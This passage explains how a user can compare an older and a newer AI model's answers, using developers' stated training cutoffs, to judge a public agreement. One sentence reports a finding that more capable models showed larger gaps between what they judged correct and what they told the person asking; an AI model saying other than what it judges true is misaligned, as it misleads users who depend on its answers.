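The user can also ask an older and a newer model the same question. The models' training cutoffs should come from the developer's documentation, because models are unreliable about their own cutoffs. Anthropic, for example, lists August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 and January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7. In *Stealth Model Swap?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that GPT-5.5 gave its cutoff as June 2024, and suspects OpenAI of secretly substituting an older model. A simpler explanation is that the model was wrong about itself, as Grok-4 was.

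Both models should come from the same developer, so that they differ in fewer other ways. Web search should be off, because otherwise both may just summarise the same pages. The comparison is informative only if the development falls between the two models' training cutoffs. The companies signed the linked-pause agreement last month, so neither Opus 4.5 nor Opus 4.7 could have learned about it in training, and any disagreement between them would have some other cause. The check will become useful once there is a model whose training data includes the public debate about the agreement.

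If that model gives a different verdict from the older one, the user can ask it which consideration changed the answer and check that independently. For example, it might point out that rivals have a reason to dispute a breakout, which anyone can confirm by rereading the clause. The user shouldn't accept the newer verdict just because it is newer, since Zyskind found that more capable models had larger gaps between what they judged correctly and what they told the person asking. Agreement between the two models is less informative, because they were trained on much of the same text and may have made the same mistake.
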